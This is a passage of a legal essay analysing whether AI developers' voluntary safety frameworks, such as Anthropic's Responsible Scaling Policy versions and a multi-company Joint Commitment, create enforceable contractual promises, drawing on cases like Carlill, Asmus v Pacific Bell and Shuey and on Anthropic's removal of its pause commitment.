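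The claim about leading the industry could instead be classed as a "stated goal." Anthropic presumably does want to lead, but it says only that it "broadly" expects to, and adds that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. A judge would find it very hard to decide whether a company that was ahead on security but behind on monitoring had broken a promise to lead.

The Joint Commitment is harder to classify, partly because the news reports differ on an important verb. Webindia123 reports that companies "must" set up the four layers, while Mascellino reports that they "should". Ordinarily, "must" suggests a duty and "should" a recommendation. The difference may not matter much here, because the signatories close by saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The natural reading is that the six companies have undertaken to set up the layers, even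 if the text only recommends them.

A company could reply that "are committed" describes its attitude on the day it signed, like the parent's policy in *Kleinwort Benson*. That reading seems strained, since people normally say they are committed to doing something in order to tell others they will do it. The missing details are a bigger problem. A company with no external auditor in November 2026 could say it was still choosing one. If it still had none in 2029, a court might find that a reasonable time had passed, as Lindley LJ was prepared to do with the smoke ball. But the company might satisfy the wording by hiring a friendly auditor to do a cursory review. According to Duball, Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement at the press briefing as "a start", which would help a company argue that the signatories had left the details for later.

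### Promises to report and promises to stop

The table's firm promises are about publishing information and letting employees speak. None requires a developer to stop building or releasing a model. OpenAI's rule on models with "High" capability comes closest, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

Evasiveness is probably not the only reason. A developer knows what publishing a report every six months involves and roughly what it costs, but not what a model two years from now will be able to do, which tests will reveal it, or how much money a delay would lose. If it promised to stop after an exact test result, a bad test might force it to halt a harmless model. Leaving the decision to its own judgment avoids that, but also allows it to carry on when it should stop.

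Precise duties make even small failures visible. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But it could not settle whether changing one set of test tasks had required a formal policy update, because the old policy was ambiguous and one reading would have required it. A court would have found the missed deadline by far the easiest of these issues to judge, but it was also among the least important for safety. Anthropic later extended the three-month interval to six months.

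Thresholds can be ambiguous too. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling productivity may not double progress if the company is short of computing power, so before the clarification a model could have crossed the threshold on one reading and not on the other.

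Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports combine a firm procedural duty with discretion over what to do. The company promises to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. An outsider could point out if a report left this out. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They could publish a bad argument for going ahead and still keep the promise to explain.

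The policy contains promises to delay development, but they depend on what competitors are doing and on how strong Anthropic finds the evidence about those competitors. Earlier versions committed Anthropic more broadly not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic put the most ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Version 3.1 states more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is not a promise, because Anthropic never needed permission to pause.

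METR's finding that nine of twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment is weaker evidence of a promise than it seems, because a framework can mention halting as a duty or as one option among several. Google DeepMind has done both. In May 2024 it wrote that, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, it "would" put the work on hold or take additional precautions. By February 2025 it had changed the equivalent passage to say that its response "may involve" a hold. Both versions contain a condition for halting, but only the earlier one looks like a promise.

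### Whether "voluntary" settles the matter

Many people would consider this sorting a waste of time because the documents are voluntary. Anthropic calls its policy "our voluntary framework". Londono and Hiscott and Hendrycks also call the Joint Commitment voluntary. On this view, a company that calls its commitment voluntary is telling readers not to expect any legal obligation, and readers who have paid nothing have little reason to complain.

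A "voluntary" commitment can mean one that nobody forced the company to make, or one that the company may abandon at will. Nearly every contract is voluntary in the first sense. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, for example, chose to offer £100 and still had to pay it.

Anthropic seems mainly to use "voluntary" in the former sense. It contrasts its policy with regulatory requirements, and says it will cover those in separate documents where they go further. Anthropic also writes "We commit to the following governance measures" in the policy, and specifies that the roadmap goals are not hard commitments. It would have little reason to single out those goals if nothing else in the policy were a commitment either. This argument isn't conclusive, since companies often repeat themselves, and "hard" might refer to Anthropic's determination and not its legal position. But it makes it difficult to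 dismiss the whole policy just because Anthropic calls it voluntary.

The Joint Commitment supports the same reading. Its signatories commit to the controls whether or not the law requires them, and they are plainly using the absence of a legal requirement to make their commitment sound stronger.

*Kleinwort Benson* is the best legal test of the contrary view and gives it some support. Ralph Gibson LJ said that the court would not refuse to give effect to the document's words "merely because the parties had referred to the document as a comfort letter". But he gave the label considerable weight, because both sides had understood that such a letter could involve a moral responsibility without a legal one. They had settled on a comfort letter after the parent refused to give a guarantee. The label counted as evidence of their shared understanding, which was partly why the bank lost £10 million.

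Readers of an AI framework may have a similar understanding. Journalists, researchers and the companies themselves have been calling these documents voluntary since 2023, and a judge could reasonably conclude that an informed reader did not expect to be able to sue. The argument would be stronger against a policy researcher than against a hospital that had read only the sentence about safeguards. It would also be stronger when the promise is vague than when it is exact. The word "voluntary" could easily lead a judge not to treat the Joint Commitment's promise of regular meetings as a contract, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss a dated promise to publish a report.

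A developer can settle the question in one sentence by stating prominently that nothing in the document creates legal obligations. The House of Lords accepted such a clause in *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, and the New Jersey court in *Woolley* told employers that a clear disclaimer would protect them. The main text of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no such sentence. Adding one would be legally easy, but it would look bad in a document meant to reassure people.

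## Finding someone who accepted the offer

Even a firm promise, such as Anthropic's to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, is at most an offer until somebody accepts it. The smoke ball company made acceptance easy by telling readers how often to use the ball and for how long. AI developers mostly describe their own actions in their frameworks. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic asks very few people to do anything. It will ask external reviewers to comment publicly on certain Risk Reports within 30 days, it gives employees a way to report breaches, and it hopes that rival developers will invest in showing that they are safe.

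Someone who claims to have accepted a commitment usually has to show four things:

- The developer requested something in return for its promise, at least by implication.
- The claimant did what the developer requested.
- The claimant knew about the promise at the time.
- What the claimant did counts as consideration.

Most people who might have accepted the offer would have trouble showing that the promisor requested what they did. The American contract scholar Samuel Williston imagined a benevolent man telling a tramp that if he goes round the corner to the clothes shop, he can buy an overcoat on the man's credit. The tramp has to walk to the shop to get the coat, but the man isn't offering the coat in exchange for the walk. Williston suggested testing for a request by asking whether the act would benefit the promisor. The smoke ball company did benefit when people used its product, because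 their use would help to sell more of it.

The Court of Appeal in London reasoned similarly in *Combe v Combe* (1951). When they divorced, a husband promised his wife £100 a year. She never applied to a court for maintenance, and when he didn't pay, she sued him on the promise. She lost because he had not asked her not to apply. A hospital that drops its own safety checks after reading a developer's framework has the same problem, unless the developer suggested dropping them.

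### Customers

Customers at least do something the developer wants, which is to pay. A customer could argue that the developer in effect said, "Buy our model, and we promise to test it properly." English lawyers call this a collateral contract, meaning a second contract alongside the sale. In *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951), a paint manufacturer assured the owner of a pier that its paint would last at least seven years. The owner told its contractors to buy the paint, which lasted about three months. The manufacturer had to pay the owner damages, although it had sold the paint to the contractors. A hospital that gets its AI model through a cloud company could make the same argument.

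But Detel gave its assurance to a particular customer who was choosing a paint. Few customers read a safety framework before buying a subscription, and those who haven't read it will struggle to show that they accepted anything in it. In *Dyer v Northwest Airlines* (2004), passengers sued Northwest for giving NASA three months of passenger data for research on airline security, despite the airline's online privacy policy. The federal court in North Dakota dismissed their contract claim, holding that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts. It also noted that the passengers had not alleged that they had read the policy or lost any money.

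Many terms of service also contain an entire-agreement clause, which states that the written terms are the whole contract. Such a clause normally prevents a customer from treating an outside document, such as a safety framework, as part of the contract. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 had one, with an exception for service-specific terms. Developers revise their terms often, so a customer needs to check the version it agreed to.

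Under section 50 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader says or writes to a consumer about itself or its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The trader cannot exclude this rule with an entire-agreement clause. Someone who chose a chatbot because of its developer's published testing promises might therefore have a contractual right to the testing. The section might not apply, because a court could class a chatbot as digital content rather than a service, or decide that a framework published to the world was not written "to the consumer". Even if it does apply, the consumer would probably get only a reduction in the subscription price.

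A hospital or bank buying access for thousands of staff can take the simpler route of asking the developer to write the commitment into their contract. If the developer refuses, the buyer has learned something about how serious the commitment is.

### Employees

Employees are in a stronger position because they already have a contract with the developer, are likely to know what its framework contains, and work in return for what the developer promises them.

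In August 2008, while the investment bank Dresdner Kleinwort was for sale, its chief executive announced a guaranteed bonus pool of at least €400 million at a staff meeting. After the sale, the bank cut the bonuses by 90%, and 104 employees sued. The bank argued that it had never intended the announcement to be legally binding. In *Attrill v Dresdner Kleinwort* (2013), the Court of Appeal ruled for the employees, who were owed about €50 million. The bank had made a definite promise about pay to its own employees to stop them from leaving.

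Some of Anthropic's promises to its staff are comparable. It says it will protect employees from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy, and it wants them to report breaches. Suppose an engineer reads this, reports that her team skipped a test, and loses her job as a result. She has done what the company invited her to do, at some risk to herself, and can point to a promise made to people like her.

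She would have a weaker case if she sued because Anthropic had released a dangerous model. She might argue that she took or kept the job because of the company's safety promises. But an employer that promises staff a bonus is plainly offering it for their work, while a promise about releasing models is mainly for the benefit of people outside the company.

### Investors and donors

Investors who buy shares from the developer can easily show consideration because they pay it money. But large investors usually negotiate written contracts with their own entire-agreement clauses, and someone who buys shares from another shareholder has given the developer nothing. The most informative case about a promise to run an AI developer in a particular way comes from a donor.

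Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*. He said he gave the money on condition that OpenAI remain nonprofit and open source. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman gave similar assurances, but wrote in his private notes that if they had switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there.

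Unlike readers of a safety framework, Musk had told particular people what he wanted, received answers from them, and paid. But he had no written contract. At a hearing, the judge said $38 million was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because it "remains a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have tied the money to a particular charitable purpose (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

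She then dismissed his claim that emails from 2015 to 2019 amounted to an express contract. She let him continue to claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). No court decided whether that contract existed. The judge required Musk to choose between some of his claims, and in October 2025 he dropped the implied contract claim in favour of unjust enrichment, which lets someone recover a benefit that would be unfair for the other side to keep.

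The trust claim went further. The judge held in *Musk v. Altman* that a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust, and left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. The trial did not settle that either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the verdict was only advisory. The judge agreed with it, however, and dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

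The result doesn't settle whether founders' assurances about how they will run an AI company can form a contract. It shows that time limits are a serious risk for anyone suing over a developer's internal conduct, because they may suspect a breach years before they can prove it. Musk testified that in 2017, seven years before he sued, he began to suspect that he was being "swindled".

Microsoft was more careful when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. It got written rights to a share of the profits and a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models. It also had OpenAI confirm in writing that the deal would not breach any obligation to anyone else.

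### Governments and the public

The governments that arranged the joint pledges knew about them, but it is less clear what they gave in return. A government might say that it held off regulating, but none of the companies made its promises conditional on that, and a president cannot promise what Congress will enact.

Even giving a company something valuable may not make its statements binding. In the 1980s Ypsilanti, a township in Michigan, granted General Motors tax relief for its Willow Run car plant. In applying for it, the company said that the investment would allow the plant to keep producing cars and employing people if demand was favourable. It later decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered General Motors to keep making the cars at Willow Run, but the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the decision in *Ypsilanti v General Motors* (1993). The appeals court thought that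 companies seeking tax concessions naturally talk up the jobs they expect to provide, and that the township had no good reason to treat such talk as a promise. Politicians should probably be at least as cautious when AI executives describe their safety plans in informal conversation.

The general public has the most to lose from a catastrophe but the weakest claim to have accepted the offer. Developers have not asked people to feel reassured, and people do not carry on with ordinary life in return for a framework. A member of the public could instead claim to be a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties intended it to benefit people like them.

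Workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh and elsewhere tried this in *Doe v Wal-Mart* (2009). Wal-Mart's supplier contracts included a code of conduct on pay and working conditions. The code also said that Wal-Mart or its agents "will" take measures such as inspecting factories. The workers argued that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor their employers and failed to do so properly. The federal appeals court in California ruled that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not taken on a duty to do so, which left the workers with no promise to enforce.

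So a court might not find a promise even when a statement uses the word "will". A developer that writes "we will monitor how customers use our models" might likewise argue that it was warning customers, not promising the public anything.

### Rival developers

Companies that sign the same pledge may have made promises to one another. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), two yacht owners had each agreed, in letters to a club's secretary, to follow a regatta's rules. One yacht sank the other. The House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other, although they had dealt only with the club, and that the owner of the sunken yacht could recover all his damages under it. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment are arguably in a similar position, since each promised the same controls and could treat the others' promises as consideration for its own. They would still have to overcome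 the document's vagueness and the evidence that nobody meant it to be enforceable.

A company can also enforce a promise that its rival made to somebody else. Motorola owned patents needed for Wi-Fi and a common video format. It had promised the organisations that set those standards that it would license the patents to anyone on reasonable terms. In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product that used them, including the Xbox. Microsoft sued for breach of contract as a third-party beneficiary of Motorola's promises. A jury awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the award in *Microsoft v Motorola* (2015).

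Microsoft and the Dresdner Kleinwort bankers won, while the airline's passengers, the township and the factory workers lost. In the two successful cases, the promisor wanted something specific in return. The bank wanted its staff to stay, and Motorola wanted its technology in the standards. The bankers and Microsoft also belonged to the groups that the promises were meant to benefit. The township and the factory workers could not establish that there was a promise, and the airline's passengers could not show that its privacy policy had affected anything they did. The size of the audience does not explain the different outcomes, because Motorola made its promise for the benefit of anyone in the world who wanted a licence. Formality doesn't explain them either, because the bank announced its bonus pool at a meeting.

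Most safety frameworks are like the airline's privacy policy. A developer publishes one partly to win trust but asks for nothing specific in return, and most of the people it might protect never read it.

### Could a rival accept Appendix A?

Appendix A of Anthropic's version 3.0 is a better candidate for an offer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic dropping its earlier pledge to pause development. When it did so, according to Semafor, one of its executives said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now makes some of its promises depend on what competitors do. This weakens them as safety measures but makes them look more like the lost-dog notice, in which the owner promises to do something if somebody else acts first.

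The relevant promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have developed, or will soon develop, a "highly capable" model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and will delay development and deployment until it can do so. A highly capable model is roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic kept the promise's wording in version 3.4, published in July 2026.

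Suppose a rival reads Appendix A, spends $300 million on safeguards for its own highly capable model, and publishes a convincing case that the model is safe. Anthropic then releases a highly capable model with weaker safeguards, and the rival sues.

The rival can show that it knew about the promise, and it has a decent argument that Anthropic requested the rival's safeguards. Anthropic says in the appendix that if other developers prioritise safety and demonstrate it, commitments like these may help to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wants rivals to be safer and would benefit if they were, which satisfies Williston's test. In *Carlill*, Bowen LJ was willing to find a request "involved in the offer" even though the company had not expressly asked anyone to use its smoke balls. But Anthropic could answer that it was describing the circumstances in which it could be more cautious, not asking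 its competitors to do anything.

The act is a bigger problem, because the promise depends on all the relevant competitors. If three other companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, Anthropic owes nothing to the two that were careful. A rival cannot meet the condition alone unless it is Anthropic's only relevant competitor. A separate promise covers a single competitor that adopts a better safeguard, provided Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. But Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to match it, and says it won't necessarily delay anything.

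Even a rival that met the condition might have trouble with consideration. The $300 million would be enough, since courts don't ask whether the price was fair. But under section 1605 of California's Civil Code, doing what the law already requires is not good consideration. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the rival could rely only on safeguards that went beyond its legal duties. It would also have to show that it adopted them at least partly in response to Anthropic's promise, not just to protect its own customers.

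Antitrust law gives both companies a reason to deny that they have a contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses the risk that regulators will treat safety agreements between competing developers as restrictions on output. A company that delays a model on its own faces much less antitrust risk than one that agrees with a competitor to do so. A judge might therefore doubt that Anthropic meant Appendix A as an offer that any competitor could accept by reading it and acting on it.

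The rival would probably lose. Anthropic describes these commitments as "necessarily high-level and limited" and warns that it will often have to use its best judgment about whether they apply. Anthropic could have made an offer much easier to accept by naming a safety standard, inviting any competitor to send an independent certificate of compliance, and promising to meet the same standard within 90 days.

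OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Felstead, contains a more dramatic promise to rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This promise would be even harder to accept as an offer, because OpenAI is not asking anyone to get there first, and any company that came close would have been trying to anyway.

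### Reliance without acceptance

Someone who cannot show acceptance may still be able to use promissory estoppel, which does not require the developer to have requested anything. If the hospital that dropped its safety checks sued on this basis in California, the developer would probably argue that the hospital was unreasonable to rely on a framework that was expressly open to revision instead of keeping its own checks. The hospital would have a better answer if the developer had promised to keep a named safeguard until a fixed date.

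English law is much less generous. The modern rule comes from *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), in which a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war. Mr Justice Denning said the landlord could not have later demanded full rent for the war years. But when Mrs Combe tried to use the same principle to claim her £100 a year, the Court of Appeal, which by then included Denning, held that the principle could not create a new right to sue. English courts also usually require an existing legal relationship between the parties.

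The hospital could therefore use promissory estoppel in England only in an unusual dispute. Suppose its contract with the developer required it to run its own safety checks, and the developer told it the checks were unnecessary. If the developer later tried to cancel the contract because the hospital had stopped the checks, the hospital could rely on what the developer had said. It could not use the same statement to demand compensation for a missing safeguard.

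Reliance is also hard to prove when a promise is published to everyone. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), the American law professor Jorge Contreras proposed that courts presume the whole market relied on a public patent pledge like Motorola's, so that each company would not have to prove it had read the pledge. He borrowed the idea from American securities law, in which courts can presume that investors relied on a company's public statements because those statements affect the share price.

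The proposal makes good sense for patents. A manufacturer that builds Wi-Fi into its products has made an expensive choice that depends on being able to get a licence, whether or not its engineers have seen the patent owner's letter. A similar choice that depends on an AI developer's safety framework is harder to identify. Insurers might set lower premiums for companies that use the developer's models, and businesses might spend less on their own monitoring. But a presumption of reliance would not help most of the public much, because they would still have to show what they had done differently and what they had lost as a result.

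Anna Beckers goes further in *Enforcing Corporate Social Responsibility Codes* (2015), a book comparing English and German law. She argues that private law should treat companies' public codes as binding commitments, even if they don't look like ordinary contracts. The argument fits safety frameworks well, since a developer that publishes one wants the public to believe it will comply. But courts have not generally accepted the argument, and doing so might encourage developers to publish less.

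German law removes the need for acceptance in some cases. Under section 657 of the German Civil Code, someone who publicly promises a reward for an act must pay whoever performs it, even if that person did not act with the reward in mind. A person who returns a lost dog without having seen the notice can therefore claim the money in Germany, but usually not in England.

If German law applied, the rival suing over Appendix A would not have to show that it had adopted its safeguards because of Anthropic's promise. But it would still have to persuade the court that Anthropic had offered a reward and that the rival had done everything the reward was for, which again depends on what the other competitors had done. Section 657 would help even less with a promise to publish a Risk Report every six months, because Anthropic doesn't offer the report as a reward for anything.

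## Whether the developer can withdraw or rewrite the commitment

An AI developer can replace its framework with a new version, much as someone who has offered a reward for a lost dog can take down the notice. Whether the old promise still binds the developer depends on how it announced the change and what other people had already done in reliance on the promise.

### Withdrawing a reward

In April 1865, the US Secretary of War offered $25,000 in the newspapers for the capture of John Surratt, a suspected conspirator in Abraham Lincoln's assassination. In November, President Andrew Johnson published an order withdrawing the reward. The following April, Henry Ste. Marie, who had served with Surratt in the Pope's army, told the American minister in Rome where Surratt was. Ste. Marie hadn't heard about Johnson's order. The government eventually paid him $10,000, and he sued for the other $15,000.

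The Supreme Court ruled against Ste. Marie in *Shuey v United States* (1875), named after his executor. The $25,000 was for capturing Surratt, and Ste. Marie had only supplied information. The government had also withdrawn the offer before he came forward. It withdrew the offer in the same way it had made it, and the court thought Ste. Marie should have known that this could happen.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an unofficial summary of American contract law that judges often follow, has a similar rule. A notice withdrawing a public offer works only if it gets as much publicity as the offer did and there is no better way of telling people. English courts haven't squarely decided the point, but textbook writers generally expect the courts to follow *Shuey*.

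A developer that launched its framework with a press campaign therefore couldn't safely withdraw it by replacing the file on its website without announcing the change. It might also have to write to people it can easily identify, such as its own staff, but it wouldn't have to ensure that every reader had seen the new version.

### Halfway across the bridge

In 1916 the American law professor Maurice Wormser imagined A offering B $100 to walk across the Brooklyn Bridge. When B is halfway across, A tells him the offer is withdrawn. Wormser thought A was entitled to do this, because B hadn't yet done what A had asked. Most people would find that unfair, and Wormser later changed his mind.

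Section 45 of the Restatement protects B once he has started the requested act. A has to give him the chance to finish, but owes him nothing unless he reaches the other side. Lord Justice Denning reached much the same result for England in *Errington v Errington* (1952). A father had promised a house to his son and daughter-in-law if they paid off the mortgage, and Denning said the father couldn't revoke the promise while they kept up the payments.

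Mrs Carlill started using her smoke ball on 20 November 1891. If the company had advertised a withdrawal on 1 December, she could still have finished the two weeks of use and kept her claim to the reward under section 45. A withdrawal on 1 January would have been too late to affect her claim, even though she didn't catch influenza until the 17th.

Preparing to perform doesn't count as starting to perform. Someone who has bought shoes to walk across the bridge hasn't started crossing it. Similarly, a rival developer hoping to accept Anthropic's Appendix A might still be only preparing while it hires security engineers.

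Section 45 also does not apply if the promisor has reserved the right to withdraw after someone has started performing. According to the Restatement's commentary, such a promisor has not yet made an offer.

### Promises that can be changed at will

In *Taylor v Brewer* (1813), a man worked for a committee that had resolved to pay him whatever it thought right. When it paid him nothing, he sued and lost. The committee had left itself free to pay nothing, so it had not promised to pay. Lawyers call this kind of promise illusory.

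A right to change the terms can have the same effect. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, told its online customers that it could change its terms at any time, with or without notice. When customers sued it for sharing their rental choices with Facebook, the company tried to send the dispute to private arbitration, as its terms provided. In *Harris v Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas held that the arbitration clause was illusory, because nothing stopped Blockbuster from rewriting it and applying the new version to existing disputes.

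Halliburton, an oil services company, had also kept the right to change its arbitration scheme. But it had to give employees ten days' notice before ending the scheme, and it couldn't apply changes to disputes it already knew about. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Halliburton* (2002) that Halliburton's promise was not illusory, so evidently even modest restrictions can be enough to make a promise count.

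Safety frameworks usually restrict how the developer can change them. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required the board to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. Anthropic also had to publish the update before putting it into effect. These rules don't limit what a new version can contain, so the board could replace a strict policy with a lax one. But managers can't just ignore a policy they find inconvenient. On this reading, Anthropic has promised to follow each version until it properly adopts another.

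### Pacific Bell's job security policy

The California Supreme Court considered a promise much like this in *Asmus v Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain them and find them other management positions. It said it would maintain this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. Sixty former managers sued.

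The court had to assume that the policy had become part of the managers' contracts and that the change mentioned in it had never happened. Pacific Bell still won, by four votes to three. The majority held that an employer can end such a policy if the policy has no fixed duration and the employer meets three conditions:

- It has kept the policy in place for a reasonable time.
- It gives reasonable notice of the change.
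- It doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned (lawyers call these "vested").

The managers argued that a promise the company could end in this way was illusory. The majority disagreed, because Pacific Bell had to follow the policy for as long as it was in force. The managers had also accepted the new terms by staying at work after the policy ended.

The dissenting judges thought Pacific Bell should have kept its promise until the event it had specified occurred. This seems closer to how an ordinary reader would have understood the policy. If a company says it will do something unless X happens, people don't expect it to stop because it has changed its mind. But the majority's view is the law in California.

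### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built the first version of its policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. It committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic also stressed this promise in its launch announcement, which said that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safeguards fall behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement on policies that the British government was promoting, called the pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of Anthropic's policy.

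Anthropic's commitment was not supposed to depend on how competitors behaved. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before substantially loosening its restrictions.

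By version 2.2 (May 2025), the exception was wider. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Otherwise, Anthropic still said "we will pause training" if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed the stricter "ASL-3" security and that security wasn't ready.

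Anthropic had also begun to drop smaller promises. In 2023 it had committed to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. According to the changelog in the latest version of its policy, it abandoned this on 31 March 2025 because it no longer expected dangerous capabilities to arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, which may well have been good. But a promise about future models requires little of a developer until those models arrive, so the developer has most reason to reconsider it just when it starts to matter.

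On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which has no general promise to pause. Only the promises in Appendix A that depend on competitors remain. In one of them, Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is alone in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

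Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", meaning one that no company can solve alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

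In its announcement, Anthropic gave more practical reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve; Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy and preferred to change it openly.

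### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's, defended the change on the day it came out. He said he had always regarded the original policy as a first attempt that would need revision, perhaps so much that people would hardly recognise it, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of the main goals. But he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and he rejected the idea that the company could revise its policy whenever it liked. He had started pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it had taken a year of hard work.

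Critics replied that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the promise that gave the policy its point. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Another said that people had chosen their careers partly because of the promise. Critics also argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can delete the commitment when the time comes to pause, which is essentially the legal objection to illusory promises.

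The 2023 text supports both sides. Anthropic said in the opening paragraph that the framework "will evolve over time", and described how changes would happen. But it also said it expected most updates to be "incremental", and called two of its main commitments "difficult, binding constraints". It probably meant that these commitments would force the company to do things it wouldn't otherwise do, not that anyone could sue to enforce them, but a reader could reasonably have taken the phrase literally.

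Karnofsky's defence works better as a legal argument than as a reply to the complaint. Anthropic reserved the right to change its policy and roughly followed the procedure it had described. But a company with the right to change a promise can still disappoint people it encouraged to rely on that promise.

### Who could have held Anthropic to the old version?

Section 45 protects people who have started to do what an offer asks. It would never have applied to an ordinary member of the public here, because the old policy didn't ask readers to do anything. Anthropic also announced the new version on the same website as the old one, which probably satisfies the rule in *Shuey* that the withdrawal of a public offer must get the same publicity as the offer.

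A customer could have had a better claim if its contract named a specific version of the policy. Suppose a bank had signed a two-year agreement in June 2025 that required Anthropic to follow version 2.2. The bank would have had a right to Anthropic's compliance with that version from the day it signed, and Anthropic couldn't have removed that right by publishing version 3.0. If the agreement had instead referred to the policy "as amended from time to time", version 3.0 would have applied to the bank too.

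Citing *Asmus*, an engineer who knew about the policy and joined or stayed at Anthropic could argue that it had become part of her contract from then on. The argument is far from certain to succeed, because Pacific Bell's policy, unlike the pause, was about its managers' own jobs.

If she got past that, Anthropic would meet two of the three conditions fairly easily. The promise to pause had lasted 29 months, and it is hard to see how a pause could be a benefit she had already earned. The third condition, notice, is more doubtful. Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months, whereas version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. Staff may have known earlier, since Karnofsky had been arguing for the change inside the company for a year. But even if a court found the notice too short, it would probably keep the old policy in force for only a few more months.

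She would also have to show that the old policy required a pause during that time. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. She would have to show that this assessment was wrong. If she could prove that a model had crossed a threshold before 24 February without the required safeguards, the new version would not excuse the earlier breach, because withdrawing a promise normally affects only the future.

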